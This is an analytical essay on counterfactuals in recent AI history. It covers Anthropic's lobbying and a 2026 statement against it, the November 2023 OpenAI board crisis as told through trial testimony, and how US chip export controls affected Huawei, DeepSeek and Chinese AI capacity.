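This strategy differs from leading by example, and critics doubt that Anthropic has followed it consistently, because they say it has lobbied to weaken safety bills. In 2024 it asked California to soften one of these, SB 1047, and after the changes it told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It is fair to say that Anthropic has supported more regulation than most of its rivals but has also tried to make that regulation milder.

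Other companies have at least started to use the same language. By late July 2026, 1,134 employees of frontier labs had signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. Altman and Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI also wants to pace development, and lists Amodei's proposals, which include outside evaluators with the same access as employees and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Anthropic's influence might explain this agreement, but so might the unusually fast progress in AI that every company saw that year.

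### The statement of November 2026

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, CAIS organised a public statement against the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic warns about recursively self-improving AI, meaning AI that builds better AI, "yet races to build it first". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuses it of using its safety reputation to attract investors and staff while quietly weakening its pledges.

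The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Irving, who had worked on human feedback at OpenAI, also signed. Within a week, more than 1,000 people had signed, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, said that "people in this coalition disagree on almost everything" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*).

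The disagreement makes the coalition impressive, but it also limits what their signatures can show about what would have happened without Anthropic. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, presumably doesn't object to Anthropic for speeding it up. The text accuses Anthropic's rivals of racing too, and singles the company out for presenting itself as the safe one. A reader could agree with all of it and still think the world would be more dangerous without Anthropic. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, went further, telling Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed".

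An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to create a race to the top and remained true to its vision of putting "safety and humans at the center". At the stock exchange on 19 November, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that Anthropic's models were safe, and to resist business or political pressure. This nearly restores the promise to pause that Anthropic had dropped nine months earlier, but without the original policy's written thresholds.

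Shareholders may test the promise. An independent trust can appoint four of Anthropic's seven directors, but the company's seven founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders support them. Each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could together override the trust in a dispute over whether to delay a model for more safety tests.

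## Did the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis change the course of AI?

The crisis at OpenAI in November 2023 probably had almost no effect on the pace of AI. It changed who oversaw the company, and it seems to have led some people who were already unhappy there to leave sooner. It could have mattered more if most of OpenAI's staff had moved to Microsoft, as they nearly did, because that would have put the best-known AI lab inside one of the world's largest companies.

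The board of OpenAI's non-profit had much the same purpose as Anthropic's trust. Its directors could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, if they thought he was failing its mission, and Altman often pointed to this power as a safeguard. The directors dismissed him on 17 November, but he returned as chief executive five days later.

### The five days

Sutskever was by then OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its directors, and he had been thinking for at least a year about removing Altman. Reuters reported that he confirmed this at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. He wrote a 52-page memo for three directors who didn't work at the company: Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. In it, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati,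 the chief technology officer.

*'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes a deposition in which McCauley confirmed six reasons for the firing. By the directors' account, Altman had told them that three changes to GPT-4 had passed a safety review OpenAI shared with Microsoft, when only one had. He hadn't told them about a test of GPT-4 in India that skipped this review, or that ChatGPT was about to come out. He had wrongly said that OpenAI's lawyers had exempted a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, from review. He had also falsely claimed that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, and he had held up the appointment of a director with expertise in AI safety. California Insider reports that Altman told the jury he "was not trying to deceive the board" and felt bad about the misunderstandings.

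Testimony and the court exhibits that GeekWire examined give this sequence:

- Friday 17 November: The board dismissed Altman at noon in California. It had told Murati the night before that she would be interim chief executive, and she warned Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard. By that night Brockman, OpenAI's president, and several researchers had resigned.
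- Saturday: Microsoft's lawyers drew up papers for a subsidiary that could employ Altman's team. That day or the next, OpenAI's directors discussed a merger with Anthropic.
- Sunday: The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that night that he was ready to hire Altman and his colleagues.
- Monday: Nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless Altman returned. Murati was the first to sign, according to Fortune (2023), and Sutskever signed too.
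- Tuesday: Altman agreed to return under a new board of three. Its members were Bret Taylor, a software executive, Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only one of the four rebel directors to stay.

The witnesses had a lot at stake. Sutskever still owned about $7 billion of OpenAI shares when he testified, Murati ran a competitor, and Musk's lawyers chose many of the exhibits to support his case. But text messages from the time confirm much of the sequence of events.

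Nothing in the evidence suggests that the directors who fired Altman planned to slow OpenAI down, so it wouldn't necessarily have slowed down if they had succeeded. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #12*, argues that they removed him for ordinary misconduct, and that his allies spread a false story about a plot by people worried about AI risk. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reports that Murati likewise called her own criticism "completely management related". This account seems mostly right. The directors wanted a chief executive they could believe, although three of the six complaints were about safety reviews.

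### How near the other outcomes were

The firing could easily have been prevented. In TWiT's *The Optimist's Gambit*, Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter and Altman's biographer, describes a year-long power struggle over board seats. The board once had nine members, and thezvi counts five of them as loyal to Altman. Three of his allies left and were not replaced. Sutskever testified that he had been waiting for a time when the majority was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. Four of the six remaining directors turned against him. The board would have split evenly if one of those four had disagreed, or if it had included two more directors loyal to Altman.

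Altman could have insisted that the board appoint replacements before his allies left. Agreeing on replacements was harder afterwards because the two sides wanted different people. The board considered several AI safety experts, including Christiano and Hendrycks, while Altman generally proposed candidates from start-ups. Toner testified that Altman had contributed significantly to the deadlock.

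The directors might also have dismissed Altman and kept Murati on their side. According to a passage from Hagey's book quoted by Reece (2025), they had counted on her to calm the staff but felt they couldn't reveal that she had supplied some of their most detailed evidence. So they told the staff almost nothing, and Murati led the revolt. As thezvi points out, protecting Murati as a source doesn't explain why they didn't give her their reasons.

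It isn't clear that better reasons would have won Murati over, because she already knew much of the evidence. She testified that Altman was "creating chaos" but that she wanted him to remain chief executive (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). But Sutskever told the court that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". The board may have had her support and lost it, if Sutskever remembers correctly, or never had it, if she only wanted the directors to restrain Altman. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, finds that Murati's records mostly make her own story more confusing.

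The move to Microsoft came closest to happening. By Saturday evening, Microsoft's lawyers were ready to file papers for the subsidiary as soon as the state office opened on Monday. Microsoft put the cost of absorbing the team at about $25 billion, nearly twice the $13 billion it had invested in OpenAI. Altman said in a statement published by Microsoft (2023) that he decided on Sunday evening to join.

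Nadella testified that hiring the team was "definitely not my preferred thing", but better than watching everyone leave for competitors. The offer also put pressure on OpenAI's directors, so neither man may have wanted to go through with it. But if the directors had held firm for a few more days, Microsoft would probably have had to hire the team.

A merger with Anthropic was much less likely. Sutskever remembered a call with the Amodeis about a plan for Anthropic to take over OpenAI's leadership. They were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended very quickly. He opposed the plan, but remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive", with Toner the most supportive. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Toner has publicly disputed his account of her role.

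Even if the directors had agreed, Microsoft could probably have stopped the merger. An internal OpenAI memo from 2019 listed mergers among the major decisions that needed investors' approval, and Microsoft had put up 85% of the money. The week the merger was discussed, Nadella objected to two candidates for OpenAI's board because of their ties to Google and Amazon. Both companies had invested in Anthropic, so he was very unlikely to let Anthropic take over OpenAI.

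By Monday, Altman's return was the most likely outcome, but the directors still had a choice. Sutskever recalled that when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner answered that its destruction could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever disagreed and withdrew his support for the firing because he expected the company to collapse. If all four directors had been willing to accept a collapse, most of the staff would probably have gone to Microsoft.

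### What the alternatives would have changed

Each row compares an alternative with what happened.

| Alternative | Pace | Ownership and control | Safety practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board never acts | About the same | Much the same, though the old directors might have resisted the later restructuring | Sutskever's safety team probably lasts longer |
| The board explains itself and wins | OpenAI slower for some months, but Altman strengthens or starts a rival | The non-profit keeps real control of a weaker company | Stricter reviews at OpenAI, but not wherever Altman goes |
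| Altman and most staff join Microsoft | A few weeks lost, perhaps less spending later | Microsoft owns the leading team outright | Probably less independent oversight |
| OpenAI merges with Anthropic | Some months of disruption | Anthropic's leaders run what remains of OpenAI | More cautious leadership, but of fewer people |

The move to Microsoft would have delayed the staff's work only briefly because Microsoft already ran the computers that OpenAI used. It also had rights to OpenAI's technology, except for AGI, so the staff could have carried on with much the same models.

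Money might have become a problem later. In 2022 Nadella complained in an email that Microsoft would lose $4 billion on the partnership the following year. As an independent company, OpenAI later raised $40 billion in a single funding round. Microsoft could have afforded as much, but its shareholders might have been less patient than investors who had chosen to back OpenAI.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, expected Microsoft to be even less committed to safety than OpenAI was. According to Sarkari Forms, she told the jury that she had backed Altman's return only because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft. Her fear may have been exaggerated, since Microsoft has its own reputation to protect, but no one could have expected its shareholders to put OpenAI's charitable mission first.

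A merger with Anthropic might not have reduced the number of leading AI labs. OpenAI's staff were refusing to work for Altman's replacement, and few of them would have wanted to work for a rival's chief executive. If most had gone to Microsoft, there would still have been three leading labs, run by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. A merger that kept OpenAI's staff would have reduced that number, but it would have needed their consent and Microsoft's.

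A victory for the board might have slowed OpenAI itself. Shear had said publicly that AI development should slow down a lot, but when he took the job he said the board supported selling OpenAI's models. Altman and Brockman could easily have raised money elsewhere. Nadella testified that he wanted to stop them from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. The firing could therefore have added a competitor, much as the 2020 split had.

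### Why the board lost

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make anyone work for his successor. On the structural reading, this limit determined the outcome almost regardless of how the directors behaved.

Employees stood to lose a lot of money. OpenAI was about to sign a deal that would let them sell some of their stakes to outside investors, and Fortune reported that Altman's departure jeopardized it. Based on Microsoft's $25 billion estimate, OpenAI's roughly 770 employees could lose more than $30 million each on average, although senior staff held much more than most.

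Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat to leave believable. Those who quit could expect similar work on the same computers, and compensation for the shares they gave up. In an interview soon afterwards, Nadella said of OpenAI that "we are below them, above them and around them". He told the jury that he meant only the technology. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who now works for one of Musk's companies, took it to mean complete control and found it terrifying, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026).

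The choice of the new board also supports the structural reading. Microsoft had no seat and no formal say in appointments, but Nadella and his colleagues discussed 14 candidates with Altman and rejected at least two, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. The board did have that legal right, but it needed Microsoft's help to keep the company running.

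On one reading, the directors could have won. thezvi thinks OpenAI could easily have carried on under someone else if events had gone differently and Altman had not threatened to blow up the company. In its public statement, the board said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid". At one meeting, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, executives told the directors that the whole team would quit unless they explained themselves or resigned within 30 minutes. Nadella kept asking for specifics and testified that he never got them.

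The preparation was poor too. Sutskever said it hadn't occurred to him to check Murati's second-hand claims with the people involved. He expected employees not to "feel strongly either way" about the firing, and avoided the internet for most of the weekend that followed. At the trial he complained that the process was rushed, the directors lacked experience and the legal advice they received was bad. A more careful board could have avoided all these mistakes. It could also have spoken to Microsoft, which didn't side with Altman at first. On the Friday, Nadella publicly committed to working with Murati.

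But thezvi understates how hard the job was by assuming that Altman wouldn't threaten to take the staff with him. Employees' shares and Microsoft's offer made that threat very effective, and Altman had good reason to use it. A full explanation would not have removed the employees' financial interest in his return.

The letter also doesn't show that almost everyone admired Altman. Campbell's testimony suggests that employees had another reason to support his return: OpenAI seemed about to collapse. Suppose every employee preferred to stay as long as at least half of the others did. The company would then survive under a new chief executive if they all expected their colleagues to stay, but fall apart if they all expected them to leave. Early signals from senior people have a large effect in such a situation, and Brockman's resignation and Murati's opposition to the board both gave the staff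 reason to expect a collapse.

Money and Microsoft made a mass departure possible, and the board's silence led people to expect one. If the directors had briefed Murati and Microsoft beforehand and published their evidence, they might have had a roughly even chance of keeping most of the company together. They would almost certainly still have lost Brockman and others close to Altman.

### What followed

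People have attributed many later changes at OpenAI to the crisis. Some clearly resulted from it, but most had begun earlier.

The crisis directly caused Toner and McCauley to leave the board. Campbell was concerned that their replacements lacked "the same kind of safety experience", the Piedmont Exedra reports. When asked in court why none of the people he had suggested for the board had a background in safety, Nadella said he didn't think safety was the problem. He wanted directors mature enough to make sure OpenAI didn't "blow up", according to GeekWire.

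Some of this might have happened without the crisis. Altman had already proposed Taylor as a director and had been trying to change the board for months. The new board later gained some expertise when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, joined it and became chair of its safety committee. Altman returned to the board in 2024.

**Safety researchers.** Sutskever left in May 2024, and OpenAI soon disbanded the "superalignment" team he had co-led, which studied how to control future models. Later that year it dissolved a second group, which prepared for the risks of AGI, and Campbell left. thezvi calls this a purge, but acknowledges that many excellent safety researchers stayed and that OpenAI has handled its releases more responsibly than several competitors.

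Sutskever probably left because of the crisis, since he had tried to remove Altman as chief executive and failed. But he had wanted Altman gone for at least a year, so they might well have parted soon anyway. The other departures are harder to attribute to the crisis. Campbell described a gradual shift from research to products over her years at the company, and Anthropic's founders had left with similar complaints in 2020. The crisis probably brought some resignations forward and removed directors who might have objected to closing the teams.

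**New companies.** Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Murati left OpenAI the same year and later started Thinking Machines Lab. Her complaints about Altman predated the crisis, and she testified that the problems continued after he came back. Both founders could raise money easily in the AI boom, so they would probably have started companies eventually even without the crisis. Neither company had displaced Anthropic, OpenAI or Google at the frontier by late 2026, so their effect on the pace of AI progress has probably been small.

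**Microsoft's own AI.** In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of Inflection's staff to build up its own AI division. Nearly losing its main supplier of models in a weekend gave it an obvious reason to do so, but Nadella had worried about this dependence since at least April 2022, when he wrote that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM and OpenAI the next Microsoft (GeekWire). IBM had made the same mistake in the 1980s by letting Microsoft supply the software for its personal computers.

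**The restructuring of 2025.** OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it would abolish the cap on investors' returns, and did so in October 2025. The non-profit became a minority shareholder, and Microsoft received a 27% stake. According to Fortune (2025), critics objected that profits meant for charity could go to investors, founders and employees. OpenAI's non-profit answered some of them by promising $25 billion for health research and helping society cope with AI.

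OpenAI had been moving in this direction since 2017. Even the cap it set in 2019 was so high that Microsoft's finance chief doubted it was "terribly constraining". Under the January 2023 deal, ten months before the crisis, Microsoft would get 49% of OpenAI's profits and the non-profit only 2% until investors had earned $261 billion, according to a filing by Musk's lawyers quoted by Heath.

The crisis mattered mainly because it changed who negotiated for the non-profit. Toner and McCauley would probably have resisted the restructuring or demanded more in return. David Schizer, an expert on non-profits whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said the organisation had given up value in 2023 and 2025 without properly assessing what it received. If he is right about 2023, the old board had made the same mistake, which weakens the case that it would have done much better two years later. The crisis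 also gave investors a new reason to want more conventional governance, because they had seen directors dismiss a chief executive with almost no warning.

None of these changes points to a large effect on the pace of AI. OpenAI lost a few days of normal work and later some senior researchers, most of whom stayed in the field. AI progress sped up a few months later, but new chips and reasoning models are more likely causes.

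### The value of exposing a powerless board

The philosopher Toby Ord sees some value in the crisis because it showed that the board was powerless. If the directors had never acted, governments, employees and donors might have kept relying on the board as a safeguard until it failed years later, when AI was far more capable. The discovery also bears on how much anyone should rely on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

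However, the board may have had some influence before its power was tested. By the directors' account, Altman worked hard to change its membership, which he had little reason to do if he thought the board was no threat to him. The crisis showed how staff and investors can reverse a dismissal, so a future board will be less likely to attempt one. The failed attempt also led to the departure of two of the board members most willing to challenge Altman.

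Exposing the weakness was also useful only if somebody then acted on it. Many of the details did not come out until Musk's lawsuit reached trial in 2026, but regulators already knew how the crisis had ended when they approved the restructuring in 2025. After the restructuring, the non-profit and the company it was supposed to oversee had almost identical boards, and Altman sat on both.

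## What did chip export controls change?

US export controls have probably left China with far less computing power than it would otherwise have, but by late 2026 they had held back its best AI models by months rather than years. The controls have had more effect on which countries lead than on how fast AI advances overall. Their effect on Chinese models may be growing, because each generation of frontier models needs more chips.

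The controls are a series of decisions by three administrations, and some of them loosened what earlier ones had tightened.

| Date | US decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | Press the Netherlands to block the sale of an advanced chipmaking machine | No machine of that type has reached China |
| 2020 | Cut Huawei off from foreign chip factories | Huawei turned to Chinese factories, and later to shell companies |
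| October 2022 | Restrict advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Nvidia sold slightly modified chips instead |
| October 2023 | Restrict the modified chips too | Large-scale smuggling began |
| 2025–2026 | Allow sales of H20 and H200 chips again | China discouraged companies from buying H200s |
| November 2026 | Require licences for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies | Chinese labs expected delays |

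### The machine that never arrived

Chipmakers use light to print circuits onto discs of silicon called wafers. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which can print finer details because its wavelength is very short. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines, and each costs more than $100 million. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, had arranged to buy one, and from 2018 the US government pressed the Dutch government to stop the sale.

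SMIC would otherwise have received the machine in 2019, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, writes in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* that industry sources told him ASML was ready to ship it in early 2020. On either date, the sale came close enough to happening to make a good counterfactual. James Andrew Lewis, also of CSIS, told The Wire China that the Dutch would have approved it if "left to their own devices".

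The AI Frontiers essay argues that SMIC would then have bought many more machines with government help and become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, behind TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Western companies might have invested less, expecting SMIC to push down their profits, as Chinese firms already have in older types of chip. China's memory-chip makers would also have advanced faster.

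That outcome would have required much more than one delivery. Later US governments would have had to let ASML keep selling and servicing its EUV machines, and SMIC would have had to master them. Samsung and Intel both have EUV machines, but neither has come close to TSMC in AI chips. If the United States had waited until October 2022 to block the sales, SMIC would have had up to three years' worth of machines. It would probably have made better chips more cheaply, but it might not have reached second place in the world.

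Without EUV, SMIC has relied on older machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. China imported about 180 of these between 2021 and 2024, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. SMIC has used them to make "7-nanometre" chips since July 2021, about three years after TSMC reached that generation, by printing fine patterns in several passes. Each extra pass costs money and can introduce defects. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* puts the cost of SMIC's next generation, 5-nanometre chips, at 40–50% above TSMC's, with as few as 20% of the chips working.

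The equipment rules of October 2022 then limited how many chips SMIC could make. Allen's sources told him that by late 2024 SMIC had plenty of lithography machines but lacked American tools for etching, depositing and inspecting layers of material. It got around part of this shortage by buying tools from other Chinese companies, which had acquired them legally for less advanced work. SMIC then planned to raise its 7-nanometre output from 20,000 wafers a month to 50,000 by the end of 2025. China Leadership Monitor likewise blames loose licensing for setbacks to Chinese chipmaking that were smaller than expected. But China's most advanced chips still depended entirely on foreign equipment and design software, according to the Lowy Institute's *Are US export controls making China's chip industry more innovative?*

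### Where Huawei got its chips

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. In 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Congress that Huawei would produce only 200,000 AI chips that year. China had legally imported about a million downgraded Nvidia chips in 2024.

Huawei also used shell companies to order chips from TSMC illegally. Allen's government sources said TSMC made more than 2 million dies for these companies. A die is a piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and each Huawei Ascend 910C chip combines two. About 75% of 910Cs survived assembly at the time, so 2 million dies would yield about 750,000 finished chips.

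Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910Cs and 600,000 single-die 910Bs by the end of March 2026. If 910C production lost dies at the same rate, those sales required about 3 million dies, so TSMC could have supplied about two-thirds of them. Lutnick's figure therefore looks far too low for the number of chips Huawei could sell, but it may be closer to the number Chinese factories could make. Better enforcement against the shell companies might have limited Huawei more than any new rule.

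Cottier and Bye (2026), from the same group, estimated how much computing power these chips provide at a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. They used satellite images to count and measure the cooling units on four buildings, worked out how much heat the units could remove, and from that estimated a capacity of 286 megawatts. They then used Huawei's sales figures to infer which chips the buildings contained.

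Three of the buildings were running, with computing power equal to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips (90% range 36,000–141,000). This is one of China's largest AI data centres, but it has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, or about 12% at the top of the range. The estimate would be wrong if the buildings held a different mix of chips, but not by enough to close the gap.

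Models of total output show a similar difference. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts Huawei's production of computing power at 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, falling to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) multiplies the number of chips by the performance of each and arrives at about 4%. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, is a major constraint. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

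Not all of this gap is due to export controls, because Nvidia would have had better designs and software even without them. But Huawei was ready to challenge Nvidia in China before 2020. It planned to have TSMC make its 7-nanometre AI chip, and the Communist Party had ordered government agencies to replace foreign technology within three years. The 2020 restrictions stopped TSMC from making the chip. For AI chips, losing TSMC may have hurt China sooner than losing the EUV machine, since Huawei already had a design and a manufacturer willing to make it.

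### The year of the H800

The October 2022 rule restricted chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and interconnect speed, which is how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Interconnect speed matters because training a large model takes thousands of chips working together. Officials expected the rule to leave China with the V100, a chip from 2017, and thought Nvidia would need years to design a better chip that complied.

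But Nvidia could comply by slowing the interconnect on chips it already made. It builds fuses into its chips to switch off faulty parts after manufacture. Nvidia blew some of these fuses to turn its A100 into the A800, which did just as much arithmetic. The A800's interconnect ran at 400 gigabytes a second, below the limit of 600, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. The newer H100 became the H800 after a minor redesign.

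Former officials told Allen that the government had recognised the problem by December 2022. It didn't act until October 2023, about ten months later, and in the meantime Nvidia sold hundreds of thousands of these chips to China. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas, puts the number at 790,000. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned Nvidia that if it redesigned a chip to get round a limit, "I’m going to control it the very next day".

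While the modified chips were legal, they were good enough that there was almost no demand for large-scale smuggling. By early 2024 smuggling was widespread. Journalists at The Information interviewed people from eight smuggling networks, each of which provided evidence of transactions worth more than $100 million. The October 2023 correction therefore made advanced chips more expensive and harder to obtain reliably, but it didn't cut off the supply. Chinese companies also kept the chips they had already bought, which they could use for years.

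### What an earlier rule would have done to DeepSeek

DeepSeek's R1, the model that alarmed American investors in January 2025, was built on an earlier model called V3. DeepSeek reported training V3 for 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to about $5.6 million, which excludes the hundreds of experiments before the final run. DeepSeek probably did use H800s, because many of V3's design features help when chips exchange data slowly, as the technology analyst Ben Thompson has argued.

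The smallest change to this history would be an October 2022 rule that restricted every chip above the processing limit, whatever its interconnect speed. Under that rule, DeepSeek could not have bought H800s legally. But High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, had already acquired more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022. Only four other companies in China had as many.

DeepSeek could probably have trained V3 on those A100s. By Nvidia's specifications, an A100 does about a third as much 16-bit arithmetic per second as an H800, and it can't do the faster 8-bit arithmetic DeepSeek also used. If the run had therefore needed three to six times as many chip-hours, 10,000 A100s could have finished it in about five to ten weeks, compared with about eight weeks for 2,000 H800s. This assumes DeepSeek could spare every A100 and keep them all equally busy.

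The H800s mattered more for the experiments. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s, 10,000 A100s and 30,000 H20s, much slower chips that Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 correction. The H800s provided about 36% of the combined speed of these chips at 16-bit arithmetic.

Without that 36%, DeepSeek would have needed methods about 1.56 times as efficient to get the same results (1/0.64). Allen cites an Epoch AI estimate that AI methods become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, DeepSeek would have made up the difference in 0.41 years (ln 1.56/ln 3), which suggests a delay of about five months.

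The delay could have been longer, because the H800s were probably a larger share of DeepSeek's computing power while it was developing V3, or shorter, because an earlier ban would have encouraged smugglers to start earlier. On this estimate, a well-written rule in 2022 would have delayed R1 from January 2025 to the middle of that year. That would have changed which models led the market that spring, but DeepSeek would still have caught up with OpenAI's o1 within about a year.

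### Did the controls hold back Chinese models?

In a July 2024 interview that Allen quotes, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the company had never been short of money, but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He said this before R1 made him famous. DeepSeek's later difficulties support his claim. When R1 became popular, the company had to stop accepting new users. It blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thinks a chip shortage is far more likely.

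Liang has also said that Chinese companies need two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. Allen attributes this to the use of H800s instead of H100s, but that seems too large a difference between the two chips. If the H800 had been that much worse, Chinese companies would have had a strong reason to smuggle in H100s while H800s were legal, and Allen reports that they rarely did.

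Allen goes further and thinks that without the controls China might already be ahead in AI. He points out that Chinese companies were spending almost as much on data centres as American ones before October 2022, and that Chinese researchers were publishing nearly as many highly cited papers. But until then those companies could buy Nvidia's best chips freely and still didn't make language models a priority. It seems more likely that unrestricted chips would have put China closer behind the United States from 2023 onwards.

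The AI Frontiers essay argues instead that the controls "have not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese model quality". Its main evidence is benchmark scores, on which Chinese and American models were fairly even by mid-2025. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) also predicted that China would match American models that year while the United States kept a large lead in total computing power. On this view, the chip shortage mainly limits how many people can use Chinese models. In July 2026, for instance, the Chinese company Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions for its Kimi K3 model because it had too few chips (Shen, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, 2026).

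China may also be wasting much of its AI chip supply in badly managed data centres. The essay cites media reports that up to 80% of the country's AI chips were idle, and suggests that state-owned companies may have bought some for political reasons. If so, each chip China couldn't get would often have reduced the computing power it actually used by less than the chip's specifications imply.

American companies that release downloadable models provide a rough comparison group, since they can buy any chip they can afford. In December 2026 the best of their models was about six months behind the frontier, while Moonshot's was three months behind, so chips aren't the only thing that determines a model's quality. But the comparison can't show how good Moonshot's model would have been with more chips, and it largely leaves out the best American developers, which mostly keep their models closed.

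Benchmark scores are also a weaker guide to computing power than they seem, because Chinese labs learn from American ones. Replies from DeepSeek's early models often identified the model as ChatGPT, which suggests that DeepSeek had trained them partly on ChatGPT's outputs, a method called distillation. Catching up this way takes less computing power than developing the leading models.

Harithas's compute model helps to reconcile these views. He estimated from shipment data that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips by the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, not counting smuggled chips or ones that Chinese companies rented abroad. He argued that the totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one lab to match the largest American training runs. He thought it could probably gather 100,000 at once, and later perhaps 300,000 to 500,000 or more, but a single frontier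 model might need millions by 2030.

On this account, the controls would have little visible effect on the best Chinese models at first and a large effect later. The Horinger estimate suggests that the large effect may come sooner than Harithas expected. In November 2026, Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents, while Colossus 2 had more than a million. Chinese labs had kept up partly by renting chips in other countries.

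### Did scarcity make Chinese labs more efficient?

In the week after R1's success, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI because "scarcity fosters innovation". Engineers who couldn't buy more chips had to find ways to use the ones they had more efficiently. Once China could make its own advanced chips, it would have both the hardware and the efficient methods.

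Scarcity was not the main reason for DeepSeek's efficiency, because the work on efficiency began before October 2022 and labs with plenty of chips were doing it too. High-Flyer was already obsessed with fast computing, since trading firms can make money by reacting a fraction of a second before their competitors. American labs had independently discovered some of DeepSeek's methods but hadn't published them. V3's low cost also fitted a trend that had been under way for years. Every lab has a reason to save computing power, since it can use the savings to train a better model.

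The controls probably influenced which problems DeepSeek worked on. Its engineers wrote some of their code in PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia's chips that few AI researchers use, to control details such as how the chips handled data. This work was difficult, and it was more useful on chips with a slow interconnect. With H100s, DeepSeek would have had less reason to do it and more time for other work.

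Any benefit from this work also went to DeepSeek's American competitors, because DeepSeek published nearly all its methods and companies with more chips could use them to train larger models. So if the controls did lead to better methods, they sped up AI a little everywhere and didn't help China catch up.

There is a stronger case that scarcity encouraged China to use its own chips, although the government had wanted this for years. FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) notes that the Communist Party's policy of technological self-reliance is older than the chip controls. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes China as "doubling down" on efforts it was already subsidising.

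The controls shifted Chinese demand from Nvidia's AI chips toward domestic ones. Before the controls, Chinese AI companies could choose Nvidia, and nearly all did. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* reports that China met less than 10% of its own need for AI chips in 2020 and 41% in 2025, while Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from over 95% to under 60%. Political pressure would have caused some of that shift anyway, but without the controls, private companies would have had much less reason to cooperate.

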